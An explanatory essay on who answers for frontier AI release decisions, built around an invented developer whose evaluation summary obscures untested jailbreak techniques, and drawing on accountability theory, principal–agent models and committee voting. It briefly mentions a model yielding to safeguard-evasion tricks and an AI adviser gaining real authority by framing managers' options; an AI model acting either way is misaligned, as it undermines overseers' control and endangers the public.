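# Who answers for a release: named officers, advisory safety committees and the sharing of responsibility

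## What it means to be answerable for a release decision that others prepare

Each time a company finishes an advanced AI model, it faces a release decision about whether to make the model available or hold it back and, if it is released, to whom and under what conditions. Several developers now make this decision in roughly the same way. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, an internal safety committee studies the results and makes a recommendation, a senior executive decides, and a committee of the board of directors may review the executive's decision.

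People answered for decisions that others prepared long before AI. Ministers sign what civil servants have drafted, and generals issue orders that their staffs wrote. One named person is responsible for the decision while others gather the evidence and frame the options, and there may be little left to decide when the papers arrive. The worry is that responsibility weakens as more people share in a decision, until nobody quite answers for it. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what "responsibility" means and on what each person involved can do.

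### An invented release

Suppose a developer called Tarn has trained a model that is unusually good at laboratory biology. An evaluation team of nine spends six weeks testing whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen, and writes a sixty-page report. On most tests the model, with its safeguards on, refuses or gives nothing useful. On page 41 the team notes that it had no time to try one family of tricks for getting around the safeguards, and that an earlier model gave way to those tricks about one time in ten. The team's manager then writes a two-page summary that reduces both points to "some remaining uncertainty about novel attacks".

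The safety committee's five members receive both documents on a Thursday and meet the following Monday. By then, two of them have read the full report. The committee recommends release, on condition that Tarn monitors biology questions closely for ninety days. The minutes record that one member would rather wait two weeks.

Tarn's rules name one executive as the accountable officer, who must explain and justify the decision and can face sanctions for it. She reads the summary and the recommendation, talks to the committee's chair for half an hour, and signs on Tuesday. By signing, she accepts the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the safeguards. The model goes on sale on Thursday. A week later she briefs a board committee, which could order the model withdrawn but leaves it on sale.

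Four questions are worth asking about each party.

| | Who can say yes? | Who can say no? | Who has seen the evidence? | Who bears the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | Cannot | Cannot, though it can ask for more time | All of it, including what it left untested | Some loss of standing inside the company |
| Safety committee | Cannot; it recommends | Cannot | The summary; two members know the full report | Little, since members advise as a group |
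| Executive | Can | Can | The summary and the chair's account | Her job and reputation, possibly a lawsuit |
| Board committee | Only by letting the decision stand | Can, afterwards | What the executive presents | Some reputational and legal exposure |

The consequences in the last column are sanctions. The people whom a misused model would hurt appear in no row at all.

The executive has formal authority (the recognised right to decide), but real authority (effective control over what is decided) usually lies with whoever has the information. If the summary had repeated page 41 in plain words, more of the committee might have wanted the extra fortnight, and the executive would probably have agreed. If so, the manager who chose the wording had no vote at any stage but was still pivotal, meaning that his choice changed the outcome given what everyone else did.

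### Accountability, and the other things people call responsibility

Accountability has a loose sense, close to "good conduct", and a narrow one. The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), argues for the narrow sense because it lets an observer check whether accountability exists in a given case. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. The consequences range from fines and dismissal to bad publicity, and they include a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision. Bovens requires only that sanctions be possible, because he thinks an actor who cannot face them is merely providing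 information.

Tarn's executive easily meets the definition, because the board committee can question her and reverse her decision. It is harder to say whether the safety committee does. Its members give the executive a recommendation and she can ask for their reasons, but they are accountable only if somebody can call them back when the advice turns out badly and act on their answer. Publishing the minutes would not be enough to make them accountable. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since open records do not by themselves bring anyone before a forum.

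He also distinguishes accountability from control in general. A board controls the executive when it forbids her in advance to release any model above a certain level of risk, but it holds her to account when it makes her justify what she did.

O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) find the metaphor of a forum too narrow and want to include the accountability that grows out of ordinary exchanges between people. At a company like Tarn, that would presumably include the opinion of colleagues, which may discipline an evaluator more than any board does. The objection seems fair as a description of working life, but an outsider can check a company's rules for a forum with the power to question and sanction, and can't learn the opinion of colleagues from them. The looser sense of accountability is still useful. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue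 from accountability as a mechanism. An executive who agonises over every release but answers to nobody has only the virtue, while a careless one whom the board can dismiss has only the mechanism.

Responsibility is a broader term than either. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished its senses with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. This is role responsibility, the duties that come with an office. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning he had the mental capacity to answer for them. Courts found him legally responsible, both for criminal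 negligence and for the loss of life and property. He was also morally responsible for the deaths.

Hart's captain is responsible in every one of these senses, but at Tarn they apply to different parties. Suppose that an attacker uses one of the untested tricks and people die. The attacker, the team that ran out of time, the manager, the committee and the executive all share causal responsibility. Legal responsibility depends on the statute and may fall on the company rather than on anyone who works there. On a common analysis, moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge, but the executive had the control and the manager had the knowledge. The executive's moral responsibility therefore depends largely on whether she ought to have known, and so on whether a person in her job should read to page 41.

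Role responsibility does fall on her. The legal scholar Peter Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that the role responsibility of people in public institutions rests on their authority and power, rather than on their mental or physical capacities. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, adds that such duties often concern results. A captain, for example, has to get the ship safely to its destination, not just try to. If the same holds for a release, an executive who says "I read everything they gave me" is describing her effort when the complaint is about the outcome. Cane is writing about public office, so applying his argument to a company executive requires an analogy. The analogy seems reasonable where the executive's decision exposes strangers to serious harm, and weaker where only customers and shareholders stand to lose.

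### Advice, consultation, approval, veto, reversal

"The safety committee was involved" could describe very different powers. Tarn could give its committee any of these:

- Advice: the committee recommends, and the executive may follow the recommendation, ignore it or never ask for it.
- Required consultation: the executive's signature does not count until the committee has given its view, but any view will do.
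- Joint approval: the committee and the executive must both say yes.
- Veto: the committee can stop a release, though it cannot order one.
- Later reversal: the committee can undo a release that has already happened.

Joint approval and veto both let the committee block a release. But if the committee is too divided or overworked to act, the release is blocked under joint approval and goes ahead under a veto. Later reversal is a weaker safeguard than either, because harm may come first. If Tarn had published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, withdrawing the model would no longer be possible.

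Management consultants have tried to standardise this vocabulary, with mixed success. In the scheme called RAPID, as Blenko, Mankins and Rogers of Bain & Company describe it, people with an "input" role give facts and judgements but cannot veto, while people with an "agree" role must sign off before a recommendation can move forward. One person then decides, which gives "single-point accountability". Bridgespan, which advises on the same scheme, describes the "agree" role as input that must be considered in making the recommendation, which is a right to be heard rather than a power to block. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its safety experts "agree" to every release, whether or not they can block one.

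The Bain partners also describe a case that favours a single decider. A division of Intel could not settle which products to develop because too many managers wanted a say. Its general manager gave the decision to one planner and limited the product managers to giving input. Some of them kept second-guessing the planner until the general manager backed the new roles, and decisions then came faster. This is a consultancy's account of its own tool, and speed is an odd measure of success for a dangerous release, but it does show that formally assigning the decision did not settle who made it.

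An override is a decision by the accountable officer against the committee's advice. If Tarn's executive releases a model that the committee wanted to hold, and something goes wrong, the minutes become evidence against her. If she holds back a model that the committee had cleared, she gives up revenue and may never be able to prove that she was right. Both risks give her a reason to follow the advice. If nobody dares to override the committee, it has something close to a veto, even if its formal role is advisory.

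### Less blame, less care

Dilution of responsibility can mean that each participant expects less blame because others share the decision, or that each participant takes less care. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other.

The blame people expect is connected to the care they take, but does not determine it. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative judgement and adjust their conduct beforehand. If fear of that judgement is the main reason people are careful, those who expect less blame should take less care. But a virologist on Tarn's evaluation team may test the model as hard as ever out of professional pride, knowing that nobody outside the company will hear her name. The executive may expect to take all the blame and still skim the report because five people she trusts have looked at it.

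Her skimming isn't obviously a fault. If the five have read carefully, an extra hour of her time adds little, and the company may take more care than she would have taken alone. Safety depends on somebody noticing page 41 and being able to act on it, which can happen even if one person reads less. The danger comes when everyone relies on someone else having read the report and nobody has. At Tarn, three of the five committee members had not read it.

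When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be difficult to find anyone responsible for it afterwards. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes the conduct of organisations as the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and he sets out four ways in which a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation to account rather than individuals. It can start at the top, so that the highest official takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private. It can pick any member and make that person answer for the whole organisation, which Bovens considers morally crude except perhaps in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. A safety committee of five might be such a body. Finally, the forum can judge each person by what he or she contributed. Bovens regards this as much the fairest approach, but it requires the forum to find out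 who did what.

Sometimes the forum cannot find an individual to hold responsible. In *Responsibility incorporated*, Philip Pettit recalls a ship disaster after which an official inquiry found sloppiness "from top to bottom" of the company, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. Pettit concludes that the company should carry full responsibility even where its members do not. The forum can then punish the company, but it is unclear whether this would make the next person who prepares a sailing or a release more careful.

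### Two opposite failures

Starting at the top can go wrong in two opposite ways, and Tarn can illustrate both. In the story as told, the executive never learned about the untested tricks. If the model causes deaths and the board dismisses her but keeps the manager who softened the summary, she has taken the blame for something she did not control.

In a different version of the case, the executive has promised investors a launch date and chosen the committee's members herself. Before the meeting, she lets the chair know what she needs, and the committee recommends release. When harm follows, she produces the recommendation and says she relied on the experts. The committee's approval shields her even though she controlled the outcome.

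The two cases look identical from outside, because in each an executive signed off on a favourable recommendation. A rule that excuses officers who followed expert advice protects the second executive as well as the first, while refusing to accept advice as a defence means blaming the first along with the second. To tell the cases apart, a forum has to know who saw which evidence and who shaped the advice.

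Setting up a committee and naming an officer are separate steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's written policy 90% for having a management-level risk committee, made up of its general counsel and three senior officers for risk and responsible AI, but 0% for naming an owner for each key risk. The scores apply only to the document, and the company may well assign risks to people without publishing that it does. With only such a policy to go on, an outside forum can write to the committee but has no individual to question.

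### Why have a committee at all?

The most obvious reason to have others prepare the decision is expertise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, and hardly any executive could judge the evidence on all of these. A committee can also include people who do not depend on the launch. OpenAI cited independence when it turned its board's Safety and Security Committee into an oversight body chaired by a university professor. However, the company's leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations, so the committee's view of the evidence depends partly on the people it oversees.

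OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail, drawing on its internal advisers and on outside experts where appropriate. This record gives a later forum something to question, but it can also help an executive deflect blame, particularly if it records the committee's conclusion but not how the committee reached it.

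If Tarn abolished its committee, the executive could no longer use its approval to avoid responsibility. But she would still depend on the manager's summary, and there would be no minutes showing that someone had wanted to wait.

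## How control can move to advisers while the officer still signs

Tarn's executive depends on the manager's summary because the manager knows things about the evaluation that she doesn't. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled this kind of dependence mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, and this section uses their distinction between formal and real authority. They start from familiar cases in which shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. In each case the superior could reverse the decision, but she holds back when the subordinate knows much more than she does and has roughly the same goals.

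### One officer and one adviser

In the model, an officer and an adviser (the paper calls them principal and agent) can carry out one of several projects, or none. For a release, a project would be a particular plan, with its own customers, safeguards and date. Doing nothing is worth zero to both. Some projects are bad enough that neither person would pick one blind, and at the outset neither knows which those are. The symbols are:

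- B is what the officer gains from the project she likes best, and b is what the adviser gains from the one he likes best.
- E is the probability that the officer learns the facts, and e is the probability that the adviser does. Each can raise the probability by working harder.
- gₚ(E) and gₐ(e) are the costs of that work to the officer and the adviser. Each further step towards certainty costs more than the last.
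- α (alpha) measures how far their interests agree, from just above 0 up to 1. If the adviser's favourite goes ahead, the officer gets αB on average.
- β (beta) is the same measure from the adviser's side. If the officer's favourite goes ahead, he gets βb on average.

If the officer learns the facts, she picks her own favourite, whatever the adviser proposes. If only he learns them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, since αB is better than nothing and a blind choice of her own could be much worse. He then has real authority. If neither learns anything, nothing goes ahead. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

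Officer: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

Adviser: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e)

The officer decides how hard to work by comparing what a little more effort brings with what it costs. In the extra cases where she now knows the facts she gains B, but she gives up the eαB that she would have got, on average, by approving the adviser's proposals. She stops where

(1 − αe)B = gₚ′(E)

Here gₚ′(E) is her marginal cost, the price of one more small increase in E. The adviser's work pays off only when the officer is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E, and it then brings him b. He stops where

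(1 − E)b = gₐ′(e)

β has dropped out because he collects βb whenever she is informed, whether or not he has done any work.

In the model, the officer works less when the adviser works more or when she trusts him more. The adviser works less when the officer works more. Each is responding sensibly to the other, and neither is lazy or dishonest.

### A busier officer

A numerical example shows how far control can move. Let B = b = 1 and α = 0.5, and let the costs be kE²/2 for the officer and e²/2 for the adviser, so that their marginal costs are kE and e. Here k measures how scarce the officer's attention is. The adviser's condition gives e = 1 − E. Substituting this into the officer's condition gives 1 − (1 − E)/2 = kE, so E = 1/(2k − 1). Doubling k from 2 to 4 represents an officer with much more work to do.

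| | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer learns the facts (E) | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| Adviser learns the facts (e) | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| Officer settles the matter (E) | 33% | 14% |
| Adviser settles the matter, (1 − E)e | 44% | 73% |
| Neither knows, and nothing goes ahead | 22% | 12% |

The company's rules are the same in both columns, and the officer signs every approval. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the officer and her adviser prefer the same project. Under that interpretation, in 22% of cases when k is 2 and 37% when k is 4, she signs something she would have decided differently if she had known the facts.

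It is less clear that the officer is worse off. The chance that the officer or the adviser knows the facts rises from 78% to 88%, because the adviser works harder when he expects her to leave him alone. Her gain falls from 0.56 to 0.51 before her own effort is subtracted, but rises from 0.44 to 0.47 afterward. Aghion and Tirole find that, in general, the superior can end up better or worse off. They also argue that the best-run firm always overloads its superiors somewhat, because an overloaded superior can credibly promise not to interfere.

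She could go further and give the adviser the formal right to decide. With these costs, he would learn the facts for certain, she would stop looking, and she would get 0.5, which is more than she gets by keeping the decision at either level of k. The paper's own cost curves rule out certainty, but the effects go in the same direction. With k at 2, she does better by handing over the decision whenever α is above about 0.38. Below that, the adviser's extra work doesn't make up for his choosing what suits him.

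These sums count only what the officer and the adviser gain. They leave out anyone a misused model would hurt, so an arrangement can be efficient for the officer and the adviser but still too risky for everyone else.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software advisers, arguing that an AI system can acquire real authority when it proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

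### What the officer can still do

Closer checking discourages the adviser in this model because his job is to find things out. Aghion and Tirole set apart cases such as embezzlement, where everybody knows beforehand what bad conduct looks like and closer checking makes people behave better. An evaluation team does both kinds of work, running tests from a fixed list and thinking up new attacks. An executive probably loses nothing by checking that the team ran every test on the list. But if she keeps overruling the team on what the new attacks mean, it may stop looking for them.

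An uninformed officer also has more power than the basic model suggests. If one project would do her serious harm and the adviser can prove what he knows, she can refuse to sign until he shows that his proposal isn't that project. This rules out the worst project, though she still won't know which is best. Tarn's executive could have refused to sign until she received a list of what the team had not tested. This works for facts that an officer can verify, such as the result of a completed test, but much less well for a judgement that no untried attack would succeed.

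The adviser may prefer the officer to stay ignorant. Suppose he has background information that would make her own inquiry easier. He can expect βb if she learns the facts and eb if she doesn't, so he gains by withholding it whenever β is less than e. With β at 0.5 and k at 2, he expects 0.5 from an informed officer and 0.67 from an uninformed one. He doesn't need to lie to her, only to leave out what would have led her to page 41.

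Time pressure also helps him. When a product will soon be obsolete, each week of investigation uses up a larger share of its life. In Aghion and Tirole's version of the model with a deadline, the officer then investigates briefly or not at all. Tarn's committee met on a Monday, and the executive signed the next day.

### When the adviser is a committee

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for deciding by committee. If each member is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time and a majority of nine about 90%. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, say the greatest strength of committees is that they can draw on different viewpoints. The gain depends on the viewpoints being different. Five people who have read the same two-page summary share its omissions, so their votes are closer to one opinion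 than to five independent ones.

The quality of a committee's advice also depends on each member doing the reading. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, points out that members gather too little information because it is a public good, which takes one member's time and effort but benefits them all. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, argues that this gets worse as the group grows, so a larger jury may decide less well than a smaller one.

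Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005) quantify the effect in a note on Mukhopadhaya's argument. In their example, a juror who listens is right 75% of the time, and the effort of listening equals a tenth of the value of a correct verdict. Jurors who don't listen abstain, and if nobody listens, the verdict is a coin toss. A juror sitting alone always listens. With five jurors who all behave alike, each listens only about a quarter of the time, and nobody listens in about 24% of trials. The verdict is then right about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% if all five had listened. The results depend on how a jury in which nobody listens is scored. Mukhopadhaya gives it zero, rather than the half that a coin toss would earn, and accuracy then peaks at three jurors.

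Bag and colleagues show that a larger jury does no harm if some members listen as they would on a small jury and the rest rely on them. Under the coin-toss assumption, a jury with one member who listens and four who rely on that member is right 75% of the time, more often than a jury of five who each listen now and then. This is a reason for a safety committee to make one named member read the whole report.

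Committee members are tempted to leave the work to others partly because each has a small chance of casting the deciding vote. Under majority rule, a member of a five-person committee changes the result only if the other four split two against two. If each of the four is equally likely to vote either way, independently, this happens in 6 of the 16 possible voting patterns, or 37.5% of the time. On a committee of nine, the chance is 70 out of 256, or 27%. It also falls when colleagues are more accurate. If each of the other four votes correctly 90% of the time, they split evenly in only about 5% of cases. In *Appointed learning for the common good*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2022) model members who consider this chance when deciding how much to learn. They propose payments that depend on the margin of the vote, and conclude that the best committee is small but has at least three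 members.

The arithmetic shows only that people have an incentive to take less care when they are less likely to be pivotal. Researchers have tested in the laboratory whether they actually do.

### When the officer can ignore the vote

These calculations are for a binding vote. A safety committee only advises, which further lowers the chance that one member's vote changes the outcome. If the executive follows the majority 70% of the time, whatever the margin, that chance is about 26% on a committee of five and about 19% on a committee of nine.

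But an officer is unlikely to ignore the margin of a committee's vote. *Voting to Persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2022) studies a committee whose members vote on a change that the officer is more reluctant to make than they are. She sees every vote before deciding, so in effect she chooses the voting rule. The more reluctant she is, the more votes it takes to persuade her. If even a unanimous vote could not persuade her, no other voting rule would let the committee's information affect her decision.

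At an AI developer the positions are often reversed, with an executive who wants to release and a committee more inclined to wait. The same reasoning applies, so the keener she is to launch, the more members have to object before she holds the model back. If all five must object, one member's objection changes her decision only when the other four also object. That happens one time in sixteen if each is as likely to object as not. Members who understand this should object more readily, and Wong and colleagues allow for that. At Tarn one member of five wanted to wait, and on this account a determined executive would have learned almost nothing from that single objection.

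### When a larger committee still helps

There are good reasons to doubt that committees should be tiny. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) models a committee whose members share whatever evidence they have gathered before they decide. If the committee is small enough, every member investigates. Above the ideal size some members stop investigating, but the loss is slight, and a committee of any larger size still does better than one with two members fewer than the ideal. This result requires the value of each further piece of evidence to fall quickly. It is not guaranteed when every piece of evidence points yes or no with the same strength, as in the jury example, where a second listener adds nothing because a disagreement between the two only produces a tie.

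The effort needed to learn anything at all also matters. Koriyama and Szentes describe a result by César Martinelli in which learning a little takes almost no effort, so each member of a huge committee learns a little and the group is almost certain to be right. They doubt that this holds when the task takes a fixed amount of effort, since a juror has to sit through the trial even if he ignores it. Reading a sixty-page evaluation is more like sitting through the trial.

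A larger safety committee should help when its members bring different expertise, can each learn something useful quickly, and talk to one another before voting. Free riding should outweigh the benefit of extra members when they all have to read the same long document and nobody can tell who has read it. Similarly, an officer benefits from leaving her adviser alone when he has to discover things for himself and wants nearly what she wants, but she loses control when their interests differ.

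A company can also change the rule for deciding. Li and Suen show that a committee which leans towards a project can get its members to work harder by demanding stronger evidence than it would otherwise need. A mildly favourable report is no longer enough, so someone has a reason to find out more. A committee that looks overcautious may therefore be acting sensibly. But if the evidence then favours release and still falls short of the standard, everyone involved would like to relax the standard. Koriyama and Szentes think that in many situations a group cannot commit itself to holding firm. Persico cautions that requiring near-unanimity to change course is a good rule only if each member's information is accurate enough. Otherwise, a single member's vote decides the outcome so rarely that members have little reason to gather information.

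### Blame, launch dates and appointments

These models leave out blame. The officer cares about the project she ends up with, but no forum calls her to account for it. One could treat a sanction as raising her stake, B. In the worked example, doubling B exactly cancels the doubling of her workload, and her effort, E, returns from 1/7 to 1/3. As she reads more, the adviser's effort drops from 6/7 to 2/3, and the chance that at least one of them knows the facts falls from 88% to 78%. If she instead expects the committee's approval to protect her from blame, her stake shrinks and she reads less.

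The models also leave out public records. Committee members in the models read the evidence only because their vote might change the result, but a member whose written dissent will one day be public has a reason to read it even when the result is certain. Inside the company, a record of overrides can mislead, because a committee that is never overruled may be powerful or may have learned to avoid recommendations the officer would reject. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring a subordinate's real authority partly by how often the superior overrules him, but they warn that the measure must be corrected for proposals he never made because he knew she would refuse.

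In Aghion and Tirole's model, uninformed decision-makers do nothing, which is the safe result for a dangerous product. At a company that has promised investors a date, ignorance may lead to release instead. Adding people who can say no won't necessarily help. Work on *consensus building* finds that a project's sponsor may win approval more easily when more members hold a veto, even if all of them start out reluctant, and that the sponsor can benefit from leaving each member unsure whether the others already support the project. Similarly, *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) finds that when only one member's vote counts, the others have no reason to learn anything, but a lobbyist who wants the policy passed supplies enough information to settle that member's mind. A launch team that needs a single executive's approval might have to supply that much information too.

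The basic models also take the adviser as given, but an executive often appoints her own advisers. Economists who have studied appointment disagree about whom she should choose. In Li and Suen's account, a decision-maker wants members less partisan than himself because they pool what they know more honestly. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that a more polarised committee gathers more information, and that the best design pairs one moderate, decisive member with others strongly opposed to that member's leanings. Both accounts assume that the person appointing the committee wants a good decision. An executive who wants protection from blame would do better to appoint people who agree with her and don't read the documents closely.

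## Whether sharing a decision lessens each person's responsibility

An executive who appoints agreeable advisers hopes that their approval will take some of the blame off her. Whether it makes her any less responsible is a moral question, and the usual argument that it does treats responsibility as a fixed quantity:

1. Every harmful outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility.
2. The people responsible for the outcome divide that amount among themselves, so their shares add up to the whole.
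3. When another person joins the decision and takes a share, everyone else's share shrinks.
4. So each person who shares a decision is less responsible for its outcome than she would have been alone.

The third premise doesn't follow from the other two. If Tarn added a sixth member to its safety committee, the newcomer's share could come entirely from the other five members and leave the executive's unchanged. But the first premise is the main problem. It probably appeals to people because of how courts award compensation. If the victims of an accident lost ten million dollars, the defendants' payments should add up to ten million, so the more one defendant pays, the less the others owe. Moral responsibility can come in degrees without adding up to a fixed total. The political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Restoring Responsibility* that one official can be more responsible than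 another even if their degrees of fault don't correspond to shares of compensation.

### Two gunmen and a hundred miners

Michael Zimmerman's *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) argues against the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity. Suppose a gunman shoots a man dead. Now suppose a second gunman fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the victim. The first gunman has done exactly what he did before, with the same intention and knowledge, so it is hard to see why he should now be only half responsible. Zimmerman holds that both men are fully responsible, though neither is solely responsible.

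The case is harder if it takes two bullets to kill the victim. Zimmerman thinks each gunman is still fully responsible, because every killing depends on other conditions, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest, and it doesn't matter if one of those conditions is another person's act. But the second bullet seems to be part of the cause, while the missing vest is only background, so perhaps each gunman is only partly responsible for the death. Even then, the presence of a second guilty person is not what reduces the first gunman's responsibility, because his part in the death would have been the same if the other bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf.

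An officer may therefore be only partly responsible for a harm because the harm required more than her act, but the number of colleagues who took part does not reduce her responsibility. Tarn's executive could release the model on her signature alone, whatever the committee said, but any deaths also required an attacker.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) criticises a related mistake about how much good or harm each person does, which he calls the Share-of-the-Total View. In his first example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them. Four others are willing to go. I can join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself. On the Share-of-the-Total View, I should join them, because my share would be a fifth of the hundred lives, or twenty. But the other four would have saved the miners without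 me, so ten people would die needlessly.

In Parfit's second example only four people are available, including me, and I could save fifty lives elsewhere. My share of the miners is twenty-five, so on this view I should leave. But the other three can't raise the lift without me, and a hundred people die instead of fifty. Parfit concludes that I should compare what happens if I join with what happens if I don't. On that comparison each of the four rescuers saves a hundred lives, with the help of the others, and the fact that these figures add up to four hundred is no objection.

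Parfit is discussing benefit and harm rather than blame, but the mistake he describes is easy to make when approving a risk. Suppose a release needs the consent of five officers and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 5,000 people, an expected loss of five lives. If each officer counts only her fifth of the harm, she sees an expected loss of one life and may approve a release she would have refused alone. But any of the five could have prevented the whole risk by refusing, so each should count all of it.

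Responsibility is harder to assign after a majority vote, because often no single member could have changed the result. Parfit argues that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On this view, two gunmen who shoot the same person both act wrongly, even if either bullet alone would have killed. He defines the guilty group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that it excludes bystanders.

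This definition is hard to apply to a committee. Tarn's committee favoured release by four votes to one. If one of the four had switched, release would still have won by three to two, but if any two had switched, it would have lost. There are six such pairs and no reason to pick one of them. Parfit acknowledges that such cases need a further claim. It seems reasonable to include all four, since each supplied the same kind of support, and to leave out the member who voted against.

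Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) let responsibility fall as a majority grows. They define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person. Each member of the majority scores 1 after a three-to-two vote, 1/2 after a four-to-one vote and 1/3 after a unanimous vote of five. These scores aren't shares of a fixed amount, because they add up to 3 in the first case and 5/3 in the last. They measure how close each member came to casting a deciding vote, which affects the incentive to read the evidence. They are awkward as a measure of moral responsibility, because a member who wants a release can cut her own responsibility from 1 to 1/3 by persuading two doubters to vote for it.

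### Finding the people responsible

The problem of many hands remains even if sharing a decision makes nobody less responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named the problem and argued against simply blaming the most senior person or the organisation as a whole. Like Bovens, he prefers to assess each person's responsibility separately. Under the test he later set out in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her acts or omissions helped cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

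The test works better when the outcome is described narrowly. After a large oil spill, an inquiry may find nobody who caused "the environmental harm", but it can probably find who skipped a safety precaution at the well. At Tarn, "the deaths" have many causes, but one person decided to reduce page 41 to a vague phrase. Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Tarn's manager might answer for the wording of the summary, the committee for making a recommendation most of its members had not checked against the full report, and the executive for signing without asking what the team had left untested.

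Thompson thinks this method eventually reaches a limit, because the harm from a disaster can exceed everything for which the individuals, taken together, could reasonably answer. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such claims of a shortfall are too hasty. But if Thompson is right, the fixed-quantity argument has another problem. Individual responsibility can add up to more than the harm, as when two gunmen are each fully responsible for one death, and in a large organisation everybody's faults together may amount to less than the harm.

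### "I only advised"

According to Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, a Chinese emperor's ministers could reportedly expect to lose their feet or be pickled in brine when his decisions went wrong. People now tend to assume that an adviser is not responsible for an official's decision unless he deceived the official or did wrong in some other way that the official could not have allowed for. Thompson criticises three claims behind this assumption: that the adviser didn't cause the outcome, that he didn't intend it, and that deciding wasn't his role. He thinks each may contribute something to a full account, but none is enough on its own to settle whether an adviser is responsible.

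The causal claim relies on the officer's free choice between the advice and the harm. Anglo-American criminal law has a doctrine that treats such a choice as breaking the causal link. The philosopher Olle Blomberg argues that morality has no such doctrine, using characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, correctly predicting that Omar will take revenge. Because Omar kills Mouzone freely, the law doesn't hold Stringer responsible for the killing, but Blomberg thinks Stringer can be just as blameworthy as if he had killed Mouzone himself.

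Most safety advisers, unlike Stringer, don't want the harm. That makes their conduct less bad, but an adviser who sees a serious risk and plays it down is still responsible, even if he hoped nothing would happen. His role excuses him least when he has real authority. If the executive approves whatever he proposes, his title is a poor guide to what he did.

An adviser's responsibility also depends on whether the advice was followed. If Tarn's executive follows the committee's recommendation, its members answer for the harms that a careful reader of the report would have foreseen, and she may too. If she ignores a clear warning, the members have a good excuse, provided the warning reached her in a form she could use. The member who wanted to wait two weeks has only part of that excuse. The minutes record his preference, but if he had read page 41 and never mentioned it to her, he withheld the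 fact most likely to change her mind.

An adviser who shapes his advice to please the officer can hardly defend himself by saying that the decision was hers if he withheld what she needed to make it. If she let him know what she wanted to hear, she can't use her ignorance as an excuse either.

An adviser is excused if he gave honest advice within his competence, made clear what he didn't know, and the officer decided on other grounds. His duty includes recording dissent, so that the officer and any later forum know the advice was not unanimous. A duty to resign is harder to establish. It is most plausible when an adviser's warnings have failed and his continued work would contribute to serious harm, for instance because the company points to his presence as evidence of safety. But resigning also removes the person most likely to object to the next release, and it warns nobody if he doesn't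 say why he left.

### "I relied on the experts"

Ignorance can excuse a person from blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but we may doubt that she deserves blame. An executive who relies on a competent committee can be in the same position, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to repeat every test.

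Thompson argues that ignorance excuses an officer only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An officer is still responsible if she arranges not to know so that she can later deny knowing, or if she fails to find out what her job required her to know. He thinks the standard for what she should have found out should depend partly on how much is at stake for society. She is responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly, even if she did not foresee the particular one.

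This gives Tarn's executive a duty to ask. She may have been unable to guess what was on page 41, but any competent person in her post knows that a team with six weeks will leave something out and that summaries lose detail. She could have asked what the team had not tested, whether anyone disagreed, and what would have changed the recommendation. If the chair had answered falsely, and she had no reason to doubt him, her reliance on the committee would largely excuse her. It excuses her much less if she never asked, or if she chose members she knew would agree.

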